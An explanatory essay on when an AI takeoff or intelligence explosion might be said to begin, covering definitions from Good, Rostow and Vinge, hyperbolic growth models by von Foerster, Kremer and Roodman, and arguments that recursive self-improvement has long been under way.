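# When did the takeoff begin? Long-run accelerating growth and the dating of an intelligence explosion

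## What takeoff, intelligence explosion and superexponential growth mean

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is a shift to a much faster pace of progress. Writers usually associate it with the time when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in machine intelligence that might follow.

Economic history makes the start of such a takeoff hard to date. Estimates of gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, suggest that growth has sped up over about twelve thousand years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) estimates that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and supposes that the earliest doublings took millennia. Whether the takeoff that people expect from AI began long ago depends largely on the meaning of terms such as "takeoff", and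 writers have used nearly all of these terms in more than one way.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966), which many authors date to 1965. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes its famous definition of such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design still better machines. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

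Good's definition combines a threshold, a loop and a speed. The threshold is very high, so a machine that designs superb chips but cannot argue a legal case does not meet it. The loop is machines designing machines. Good left the repetition implicit, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research group Forethought, describes one AI system building a second, which builds a third, each better at building AI than the last. Good inferred the speed but gave no rate. A loop need not lead to an explosion, because each round may bring a smaller gain than the one before. Thorstad, who doubts that an explosion will happen, takes Good to be claiming that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate, and he concentrates his criticism on that claim.

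These parts could arrive years apart. Good (1959) had earlier used a weaker condition. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" to start designing a better one. A machine could reach that point well before it surpassed every human at everything, so his two conditions can give different start dates.

Recursive self-improvement is an even looser term. It means a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even where humans do almost all of the work and the gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement in this wide sense has begun, because AI systems already help to write the code of new AI systems, but that doesn't imply that an explosion has begun. If the designers need not be machines, then human societies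 that invent writing, printing and laboratories, and use them to invent more, also start to look like recursive self-improvement.

### Where "takeoff" comes from

Economists used the term "take-off" before AI researchers did. *Historical growth modelling* traces it to a 1952 book by the economic historian W. W. Rostow, who defined take-off as a rise in the volume and productivity of investment "such that a sustained increase in per capita real income results". A working paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The take-off into self-sustained growth* (1955), and a 1956 journal article developed the idea. The best-known version is in Rostow's *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), where take-off is the third of five stages that economies pass through. During take-off, investment rises from around 5% of national income to 10% or more, new industries reinvest their profits in new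 plant, and growth becomes normal for the society within a decade or two.

Rostow placed Britain's take-off in the two decades after 1783, that of France and the United States in the decades before 1860, and Japan's in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. He knew that the causes went back further. He assigned the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries to an earlier stage, the "preconditions", and accepted that everything behind the break-up of the Middle Ages had some bearing on it. His start date therefore depends on his choice to count from when growth became self-sustaining rather than from when its causes first appeared. His take-off also ends in steady growth, so it is a phase transition, meaning a one-off change from one kind of growth to another.

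By September 1998 people were using the word takeoff in discussions of machine intelligence. In an exchange among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge sorted possible futures into no singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff". By singularity he meant the change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge gave no source for the word takeoff in his post, so it is only a guess that he took it from Rostow, and both men may have been thinking of aircraft.

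The puzzle about dates came up in the same exchange. Vinge recalled that when he described a gentle version of the transition at an AI conference in 1982, someone in the audience said it "had happened centuries ago". Another participant, Damien Sullivan, argued that firms, money, writing and law already add up to superhuman intelligence, so the singularity "happened already. Or we're in it". The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection. He argued that faster processors could not fully explain faster progress, because progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster.

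### Three senses of "fast"

A takeoff can be called fast in the sense that it takes little calendar time. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said a soft takeoff would take years and a hard one perhaps less than 100 hours. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years. The Alignment Forum entry *AI takeoff* also counts takeoffs lasting months as hard.

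A takeoff can also be fast in the sense that growth is steep compared with the growth before it. Vinge used this sense in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution. This sense depends heavily on the baseline. British growth after 1783 looks fast compared with growth in the Middle Ages but slow compared with growth in the twentieth century.

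Finally, people call a takeoff fast when it comes too suddenly to give warning. Vinge thought in 1993 that the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and in 2005 he compared its precursors to those of an avalanche or an earthquake.

Vinge's "hard takeoff" combines brevity with lack of warning, which can cause confusion because a takeoff's length doesn't determine how important, abrupt or predictable it is. Rostow's British take-off lasted twenty years, which is slow by Vinge's standard, yet Rostow considered it the great watershed in the life of a modern society. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18. A year and a half is moderate on Bostrom's own scale, but more growth occurs in the last 0.1 months, about three days, than in all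 the time before. Anyone who measured the first doubling and knew the shape of the curve would have had ten months' notice.

A start date has to meet different requirements under each sense. Measuring a takeoff's length in calendar time requires both a beginning and an end, and Vinge conceded that people might argue about both in a soft takeoff.

### Exponential and superexponential growth

Under exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant. Under superexponential growth, the percentage rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares two imaginary economies that both start at 100 and take 100 years to double. The exponential economy takes another 100 years for its next doubling, while the superexponential one takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on.

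| Year | Exponential: size | Growth per year | Superexponential: size | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.69% | 100 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 141 | 0.69% | 133 | 0.67% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.69% | 200 | 1% |
| 150 | 283 | 0.69% | 400 | 2% |
| 175 | 336 | 0.69% | 800 | 4% |
| 190 | 373 | 0.69% | 2,000 | 10% |
| 199 | 397 | 0.69% | 20,000 | 100% |

For the first century, the superexponential economy is the smaller of the two. Someone living in year 50 with rough records could hardly tell which economy they were in. The doubling times of 100 years, 50 years, 25 years and so on add up to 200 years, so infinitely many doublings happen before year 200.

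"Accelerating growth" can mean two things. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the number of units added each year, from relative growth, the percentage added. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. It can also be slow, since a quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. The disputed claim about history is that the percentage has risen.

### The growth equation and its singularity

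One equation covers both columns of the table:

g = s·y^B

Here y is the quantity that grows, such as GWP, and g is its growth rate as a fraction per year. The constant s sets the general pace. The growth exponent B measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. If B = 0, y^B equals 1 at every size and growth is exponential at the rate s. If B is above 0, a bigger economy grows at a higher percentage rate, and growth is hyperbolic (some authors use that name only for B = 1). The superexponential economy in the table has B = 1, so its growth rate doubles whenever its size doubles.

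Since g is the yearly increase divided by y, the equation amounts to dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Integrating it for B above 0 gives

y = [s·B·(T − t)]^(−1/B)

so y is proportional to (T − t)^(−1/B), where t is the current date and T is the date at which the bracket shrinks to zero and y becomes infinite. Putting this y back into the first equation cancels s and leaves

g = 1/(B(T − t))

The growth rate g depends only on B and the time left, which equals 1/(B·g). For example, B = 1 and g = 0.5% give 200 years, as in the table's first row. Each doubling uses up the same share of the remaining time, 1 − 2^(−B), which is half for B = 1 and about 29% for B = 0.5.

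Historical estimates allow a rough check. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the economist Bradford DeLong's figures for world output and finds that doubling the world economy multiplied its absolute yearly increase by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, which puts B between 0.5 and 0.75. At a growth rate of 1% a year, the formula then leaves 133 to 200 years. AI Impacts gives about 200.

The date T is a finite-time singularity, but the infinite value need not be taken literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* follows physicists in treating a singularity in a model as a sign that something outside the model must take over before that point. The model must fail by T and may fail much earlier. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and, evidently as a joke, dated infinite population to Friday 13 November 2026. As Roodman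 recounts, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, so the curve stopped working 58 years before its T.

The estimate of T also depends on which period of history is used to fit the curve. AI Impacts finds that growth between 0 and 500 CE implies a date between 1700 and 2000, while growth between 500 and 1000 CE implies one around 2100. This is a good reason to distrust T as a forecast, but a weaker reason to reject the curve as a description of the past, since a hyperbola can fit growth over many orders of magnitude before it stops fitting.

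Some superexponential growth has no T. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of size, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the total time they take still grows without limit. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, there is also no T whenever one round of the feedback loop has a minimum duration. So showing that growth has accelerated doesn't by itself show that it is heading for a singularity.

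### Rough growth rates, and four positions

The historical numbers behind the dispute are estimates, and their quality is also contested. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE, for example, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

| Period | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, before about 10,000 BCE | Probably under 0.001% | 70,000 years or more | Inferred from AI Impacts, whose growth rates span five orders of magnitude |
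| Mostly farming, 10,000 BCE to 1820 | About 0.05% | About 1,300 years | Calculated from Roodman's $1.6 billion and $741 billion |
| Industrial, 1820 to 2019 | About 2.3% | About 30 years | Calculated from Roodman's $741 billion and $73.6 trillion |

Each row is an average, and an average conceals what happened inside the period. A farming era that crept along at 0.05% throughout and one that began far below that rate and ended far above it would produce the same middle row. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, asks which pattern describes history better: exponential growth with occasional step changes, or superexponential growth. That question concerns the shape of the curve. A separate disagreement concerns who or what has to be doing the improving before the word "explosion" applies. Between them they produce four positions:

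- All of history is one accelerating curve, as in the models of the economist Michael Kremer and of Roodman, and a fast AI takeoff would continue a trend older than writing.
- An intelligence explosion has been under way for centuries, because societies were using their inventions to become better at inventing long before they had computers.
- Growth came in a few separate jumps, to farming and then to industry, and each jump has its own date, as a jump driven by AI would.
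- An intelligence explosion starts only when machines do the research that improves machines, however quickly the human economy grew beforehand.

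## The view that all of history is one accelerating curve

On this view, a single growth equation, g = s·y^B with a constant B above 0, describes all of human history. A Neolithic village and an industrial city lie on the same curve, and the city's economy grows faster because more people, tools and ideas came before it. Modern growth then needs no special cause, and a speed-up driven by AI would continue the same curve.

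Most of the case for this view rests on three models. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the curve to world population. In 1993, Michael Kremer offered an economic explanation for it and a test that doesn't depend on the fit. In 2020, David Roodman fitted it to world output and allowed for random variation.

### Infinite population on a Friday

Biologists often assume that a growing population gets in its own way. Animals compete for food, growth slows, and numbers level off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who were electrical engineers, suggested that people might differ because they can communicate. People form coalitions, and a species that cooperates closely enough resembles a single player in a game against nature. More people could then mean faster growth. They wrote the growth rate of a population of N people as

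growth rate = a·N^(1/k)

which is the equation above with a in place of s and 1/k in place of B. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The best-fitting constants, which *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) restates, were K = 179 billion, t₀ = 2026.87 and k = 0.99. That makes B about 1.01, so the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to population. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was 7%.

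The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, though the curve did fit the population data. The engineers also claimed, without showing their working, that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If they were right, the population record already pointed towards the twenty-first century long before anyone built a steam engine, which is the kind of evidence the single-curve view needs.

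Part of the paper was satire. Pessimists of the time feared famine, and the engineers replied that technology had always kept up with population, so people's descendants would be squeezed to death instead of starving. Their practical proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would match births to deaths by cutting the average family to just over two children. They claimed only that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* said that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold population in check. The title of the engineers' 1962 follow-up, listed in a bibliography by Umpleby, contrasts "projections" with "forecasts".

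It did not, and the Friday has passed. HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*, a German-language news summary, gives the current population as about 8.3 billion. The table compares the curve, calculated from the constants above, with Kremer's population figures up to 1990 and the United Nations figure for 2024 that HeadTopics reports.

| Year | People on the curve | People, estimated | Yearly growth over the next decade, on the curve | Yearly growth over the next decade, estimated |
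|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 3.1% | – |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion | – | – |

By 2020 the curve required population growth of around 15% a year, while actual growth, on Roodman's figures, was about 1%. The UN projection reported in HeadTopics has population peaking near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, an average growth of roughly 0.4% a year until then. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that on the 1960 curve population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

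Writers disagree about when the curve failed, and the table suggests why. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the divergence to the late 1970s, about when the curve's growth rate moved above the real one. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, puts it around 1993. Real population had been ahead of the curve since 1960, so the curve did not overtake it until the 1990s. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve came closer to the real population in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections did.

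A newer fit gives less support to the idea that one curve describes all of history. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds that population from 1700 to 2000 follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030, very close to the date calculated in 1960. But it also finds that the same hyperbola doesn't fit the centuries before 1700, and that the number of people added each year quadrupled around 1693. The engineers who calculated the earlier date also had no economic model of why population should grow this way.

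### Kremer's loop from people to ideas to more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one. He starts with a world that makes its output Y from technology A, people p and land L:

Y = A·p^α·L^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the population on the same land less than doubles output. Land is fixed, so Kremer sets L to 1. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows.

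Next he assumes a Malthusian economy. If income rises above some level m, population grows until income is back at m, and if income falls below m, population shrinks. Setting A·p^(α−1) equal to m and solving for p gives

p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

Technology therefore determines how many people the land supports. In growth rates,

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A)/(1−α)

With α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology leads to 3% more people.

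The last assumption concerns ideas. A plough design costs the same to invent whether ten farmers use it or ten million, and economists call goods with this property nonrival. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. Writing r for research productivity per person,

growth rate of A = r·p

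Putting this into the previous equation gives

growth rate of p = r·p/(1−α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is the growth equation with B = 1 and s = r/(1−α), and its exponent is close to the one the engineers found by fitting.

Countries can use inventions from elsewhere, so the model doesn't predict that those with more people will be richer. Kremer's example is Belgium, which was richer than Zaire despite having fewer people. He therefore tests the model on the world as a whole or on societies that had no contact with one another.

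The most doubtful step is perhaps the one about ideas, because it assumes that each inventor improves everything known so far by some percentage. Kremer shows that B stays above 0 under a much weaker assumption, so growth still accelerates, though less sharply. If each invention instead adds a fixed absolute amount to technology, the same effort yields a smaller and smaller percentage gain, and the growth rate of A is r·p/A. Since A rises with p^(1−α) in a Malthusian economy, population growth is then proportional to p^α, and B is about two-thirds.

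Kremer also considers a rival account in which technology speeds up its own growth, regardless of population size. To match the population record, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology about doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have been eight times higher by the 1990s, but no such acceleration occurred.

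His model also explains why population growth eventually slows. In a fuller version, population takes time to respond to income. As technology accelerates, births can no longer keep pace, so income per person rises, and beyond a certain level richer parents have fewer children. Kremer notes that without this demographic transition, his equation too would produce infinite population in finite time. The failure of the 1960 projection therefore does not count against his model, which predicts that population will fall below the curve because people grow rich.

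### Kremer's data and the isolated regions

Kremer assembled population estimates from one million BCE to 1990 and regressed the growth rate in each of 37 periods on the population at its start. If technology improved independently of population, the slope would be zero. Instead, each extra billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more growth a year, with a standard error of 0.026 and an intercept of almost exactly zero. The line predicts growth of about 0.5% a year for the 900 million people of 1800, against an estimated 0.6%, and 0.002% for the 4 million of 10,000 BCE, against an estimated 0.0045%. Extended from the 5.3 billion people of 1990, it has population reaching infinity about 36 years later, in 2026, the same year the engineers found. The match is not very surprising, since Kremer and the engineers were fitting nearly the same curve to much the same history.

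The regression explains 92% of the variation in growth rates, but that figure overstates how well the model fits, because ancient growth rates are all close to zero and the modern points dominate. When Kremer gives longer periods more weight, the slope hardly changes (0.504), but the share of variation explained falls to 62%. Other compilers' population estimates give slopes from 0.50 to 0.82. When he estimates the exponent instead of assuming B = 1, he gets values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he includes the years after 1960.

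He has a decent answer to the worry that the compilers built the acceleration into their guesses. His main source for the period since 10,000 BCE, an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, describes population as jumping after major inventions and then levelling off. If that view influenced their estimates, it should have made them fit his smooth curve less well. Critics have continued to doubt the ancient figures, though.

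His second test depends much less on those figures. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Each region then relied on its own inventors for more than eleven thousand years. If the regions all started with similar technology and the same population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have developed technology faster.

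By 1500, the four large regions ranked in technology in order of their size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then by mainland Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians came last. By Kremer's account, they lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the population died out about four thousand years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer puts the chance of the four regions falling in this order at 1 in 24 if population had no effect on technology, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

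He then set the model's one free parameter to match the Old World's population density in 1500 and calculated the densities this implied for the other regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500, estimated | People per km², predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
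| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model roughly matches the huge gap between the Old World and Australia, and it correctly predicts that Australia and Tasmania barely grew. Its estimate for the Americas is off by a factor of six. It also requires population to affect growth about six times as strongly as the regressions indicate. Kremer suggests that poor data, differences in land quality and limited contact across the Sahara explain some of these discrepancies, and accepts that his simple equation may also be at fault.

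Odds of 1 in 24 are suggestive, but with only four regions we can't separate the effect of having more inventors from other effects of a bigger landmass, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate. The test is still valuable because its evidence for the mechanism predates 1500, so no modern data point can drive the result.

Kremer found it ironic that growth theorists were building models with sharp breaks when most development economists had given up Rostow's idea of a take-off. He complained that in models that divide history into stagnation followed by growth, the wheel, the plough and Euclid's geometry belong to the period of stagnation.

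### Roodman's curve for world output

Kremer's feedback loop depends on births, so it weakens once rising incomes no longer lead families to have more children. Roodman instead tracks gross world product (GWP), because he considers output a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. He starts in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are even more conjectural.

His economic argument begins with Robert Solow's growth model, in which output comes from labour, capital, skills and technology. Societies reinvest part of their output in capital and skills, but technology improves at a steady rate for unexplained reasons, which keeps growth steady. Roodman asks what happens if societies also invest in technology. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. In the first generation it doubles its labour, capital and skills, which doubles output, and it doubles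 its technology, which doubles output again, to 4. It now has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Because both technology and the other inputs have tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation. He finds that an economy of this kind generally either explodes in finite time or decays towards nothing. Under broadly plausible assumptions it explodes, even if ideas are becoming harder to find.

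Roodman then plots GWP against the number of years left before 2047, with both scales logarithmic. Exponential growth would appear as a curve on this chart, but the historical estimates lie close to a straight line, with the farming and industrial revolutions as small ripples on it. The slope of the line corresponds to a B of about 0.55. Each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by nearly half and takes about a third of the time remaining before 2047.

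A straight line on that chart means there is no distinct point where fast growth begins, which makes a takeoff hard to date. Every tenfold drop in the time remaining multiplies GWP by about 60, whether the drop is from 10,000 years to 1,000 or from 100 years to 10, so the curve looks the same at every scale. Someone who accepts it can put the start of the takeoff at the start of the data, or choose a threshold such as 1% growth a year, but the curve gives no reason to prefer one threshold over another.

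### Chance, and the date of the explosion

No smooth curve can reproduce the fall of Rome or the Black Death. Roodman wanted a model in which such events happen and affect later growth, because an economy that loses a third of its people also loses the inventions they would have made. He also hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable. So he used stochastic calculus, which traders use to price stock options. At every instant, his model economy undergoes a random change as well as one that depends on its size, and he estimates the strength of both from the historical record.

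He then used the fitted model to simulate alternative histories, each starting from the $1.6 billion of output estimated for 10,000 BCE. In a set of twenty, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. The median year of explosion is 1527. Real history had not exploded by 2019, which puts it at least 492 years behind the median, a small delay over about 12,000 years. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, although growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted.

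When Roodman restarts the simulations from 2019, when world output was $73.6 trillion, the median moves to 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range describes how precisely he can estimate the median if the model is right. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong, and growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

The spread narrows so much over time because early luck has far longer to compound. If a run of good harvests leaves the economy 10% larger than it would have been, then with B at 0.55 the time left before the explosion falls by about 5%. That brings the explosion forward by some 600 years if the harvests come in 10,000 BCE, but by only about 17 months if they come in 2019. Roodman imagines that in a world where the explosion comes early, someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and breakthroughs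 snowballed from there.

If the model is roughly right, an explosion is almost certain to happen eventually, but its date depends heavily on luck. A simulated world starting in 10,000 BCE has a 1 in 100 million chance of never exploding, yet the explosion can arrive several thousand years before or after the median date. People living through a takeoff in the twenty-first century would be wrong to infer from the date that its causes are recent, since the same causes acting from the same starting point could have produced it in the Bronze Age.

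"Luck" in this model means everything that its single variable doesn't capture, including geography, institutions and disease. A richer model might explain some of it and so narrow the spread. Roodman also had to estimate the size of the jolts from only one real history.

### What the infinity means

Even with chance included, the model that best fits the past still goes to infinity, which is impossible. Solow once joked about this sort of result, saying it is one thing to claim that a quantity will eventually pass any limit and quite another to claim that it will do so "before Christmas".

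Roodman thinks dismissing the prediction for that reason would be a mistake. His equations treat innovation as an endless series of infinitely small steps that spread around the world at infinite speed. Real inventions take time to spread, and an economy that advances in steps of finite length grows very large but never infinite. An enormous expansion is still possible without the infinity, and he considers AI its most plausible cause.

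The acceleration could also end in collapse. In one version of the model, Roodman adds a stock of natural resources that production uses up and sunlight slowly replenishes. The resources at first bring the explosion forward by a thousand years, but the boom then exhausts them and output crashes. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because the simulated people never change their behaviour as the resources run out. But the result shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration of the past without predicting endless growth. He therefore reads the infinity as a sign of instability. An economy whose growth rate rises with its size tends to diverge, upwards or downwards, and he regards the steady growth of rich countries over the past century as a poor guide to the long run.

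Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, say that a singularity never occurs in nature but does "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", much as a critical point in physics marks an abrupt change of phase. This gives the date T more meaning than Roodman's reading does, since such a change should happen near it.

World population is the only case in which the projected date of infinity has already arrived. Falling birth rates did end two thousand years of accelerating growth, but the slowdown began almost six decades before that date and has been gradual. On this evidence, a singularity in a growth curve may be a fair warning that growth will stop following the curve, but it predicts the timing poorly and doesn't indicate whether growth will then explode, collapse or merely slow down.

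## The view that an intelligence explosion has been under way for centuries

The growth models describe how fast population and output rose, but do not establish whether the process behind the rise was an intelligence explosion. Some writers think it was, and that it is still going on. The best-known statement of this view comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He said he did expect an explosion, but that it would be business as usual, because "we're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades". He added that automation has been spreading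 for hundreds of years. He sees compilers, which translate readable code into machine instructions, as part of the same process as the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

He claims that inventions have long helped people to invent more, and that the result has been explosive. Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts the first claim, but even writers who describe the feedback loop as he does disagree with him about the second.

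### People and machines as one system

The fullest case for the view is Tim Tyler's undated essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. Tyler argues that an explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and that people and machines together already form one. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, or build one without sophisticated machinery. He thinks Good was wrong to tie the explosion to a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task.

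Many of Tyler's examples come from programming. When he started, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, and fitting programs into that space took up much of his time. Software now manages memory, reorganises code and finds many errors automatically. In a more recent example, the newsletter Understanding AI counted more than 30 cases in which Meta used its Llama language models to filter or generate training data for their successor, Llama 3.

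Tyler argues that networks of people equipped with machines design today's machines, and that both the equipment and the networks keep improving. This is a reply to the objection that half of the system isn't improving because individual people aren't getting any cleverer. The reply seems right, because a feedback loop exists if the designer as a whole gets better at designing, even if one part of it stays the same.

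He is less convincing about what happens when people are no longer involved. He expects no sudden speed-up, because machines will be writing most of the code by then and people will only gradually stop reviewing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a similarly gradual change inside one company, though it took only a few years. Between 2021 and 2023 its staff wrote code themselves, from 2023 they copied short snippets from chatbots, and in 2025 and 2026 coding agents began to write and edit entire files.

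But suppose a new version of some program takes 100 days, 90 of machine work and 10 of human review. Dropping the reviews would save a tenth of the time. If the machines then become a hundred times faster, their work takes less than a day while the reviews still take 10, so dropping the reviews would make the whole process about twelve times faster. Patel made a related point to Karpathy: when machines do 99% of a job, the remaining 1% holds up everything else. Tyler's smooth exit therefore depends on people cutting back their reviews about as quickly as the machines speed up.

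### Tools that help to build tools

The writer Magnus Vinding argues that the intelligence explosion began long before computers. He distinguishes two meanings of intelligence. One is individual cognitive ability, roughly what IQ tests try to measure. The other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, such as sending a spaceship to the moon, which also depends on tools, materials and other people.

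Vinding then contrasts two models of progress. In Model 1, individual cognitive ability is by far the main driver of growth and the main limit on it, so growth should explode once machines surpass people at enough mental tasks. In Model 2, cognitive ability is one limit among many, alongside scientific instruments, energy, mining and manufacturing. Each generation of tools largely determines which tools people can build next. Vinding finds significant recursive self-improvement by 1500 on this model, spread across the whole set of tools. By 1950 people depended so heavily on their tools that the sudden loss of combustion engines or telecommunications would have shrunk the economy.

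His best evidence is that human brains have hardly changed. Some groups who lived more than 20,000 years ago may have had brains 15 to 20% larger than the modern average, yet they had almost no economic growth. The changes since then were mostly in culture and equipment. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes the same argument about mental tools in a 2021 essay that Brain Networks Laboratory (2021) quotes. Double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates helped people invent more powerful tools without making anyone more intelligent, and Chiang concludes that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation.

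Vinding accepts that people have long used technology to improve technology, but he doesn't call this an explosion. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers that design the next chips. The company has improved itself this way for decades, but like most large technology firms it grew more slowly as it got bigger. Vinding argues that if better software removed one limit, others such as energy and hardware production would soon take its place. So he thinks the question is really whether the whole economy can explode.

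He doubts it, partly because world economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, while computers were outdoing people at more and more tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because population growth roughly halved over the same period, which by itself accounts for nearly half of the fall. Still, anyone who thinks an explosion is under way has to explain why growth has been slowing for half a century.

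### From the first brains to the first compilers

These writers agree that the loop is old, but their starting dates are hundreds of millions of years apart. Tyler traces the explosion to the first brains, because a brain lets an animal simulate an action before risking it. He thinks the process sped up when animals began using their intelligence to choose mates, and again with culture, tools and the internet. Vinding dates the loop to about the beginning of toolmaking. A reader of Understanding AI points to an essay in which the statistician Cosma Shalizi says the Industrial Revolution was the singularity. Karpathy's "decades" go back to the early days of software, and his "hundreds of years" to the first factories.

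The date each writer gives for the start of the explosion depends on what they take the self-improving system to be. Self-improvement is less than a century old if the system is software and its programmers, but older than the dinosaurs if it is anything that models the world and gets better at doing so. Tyler goes further and calls the wider "technology explosion" just another name for evolution, which makes it hard to see why his account should start with brains.

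His figures also fit a smooth explosion poorly. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimates that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size roughly every fifteen million years since the Cambrian explosion 550 million years ago, and that the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. A steady doubling time means that nervous systems grew exponentially, at a constant rate, for half a billion years. The acceleration comes from switching from nervous systems to machines, and from size to processing power, which looks more like a jump.

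Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the intelligence explosion, objected to this kind of stretching in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). If "self-improving" means having any positive feedback loop, he wrote, the world is full of self-improving systems, including nuclear weapons, in which each neutron releases more neutrons. We can't tell from the shared label how fast each system runs. His objection is fair against the loosest uses of the term, but most of the human story would still count as self-improvement under a narrower test, such as requiring that a system's output improve its ability to invent. That test would exclude a nuclear chain reaction but include writing.

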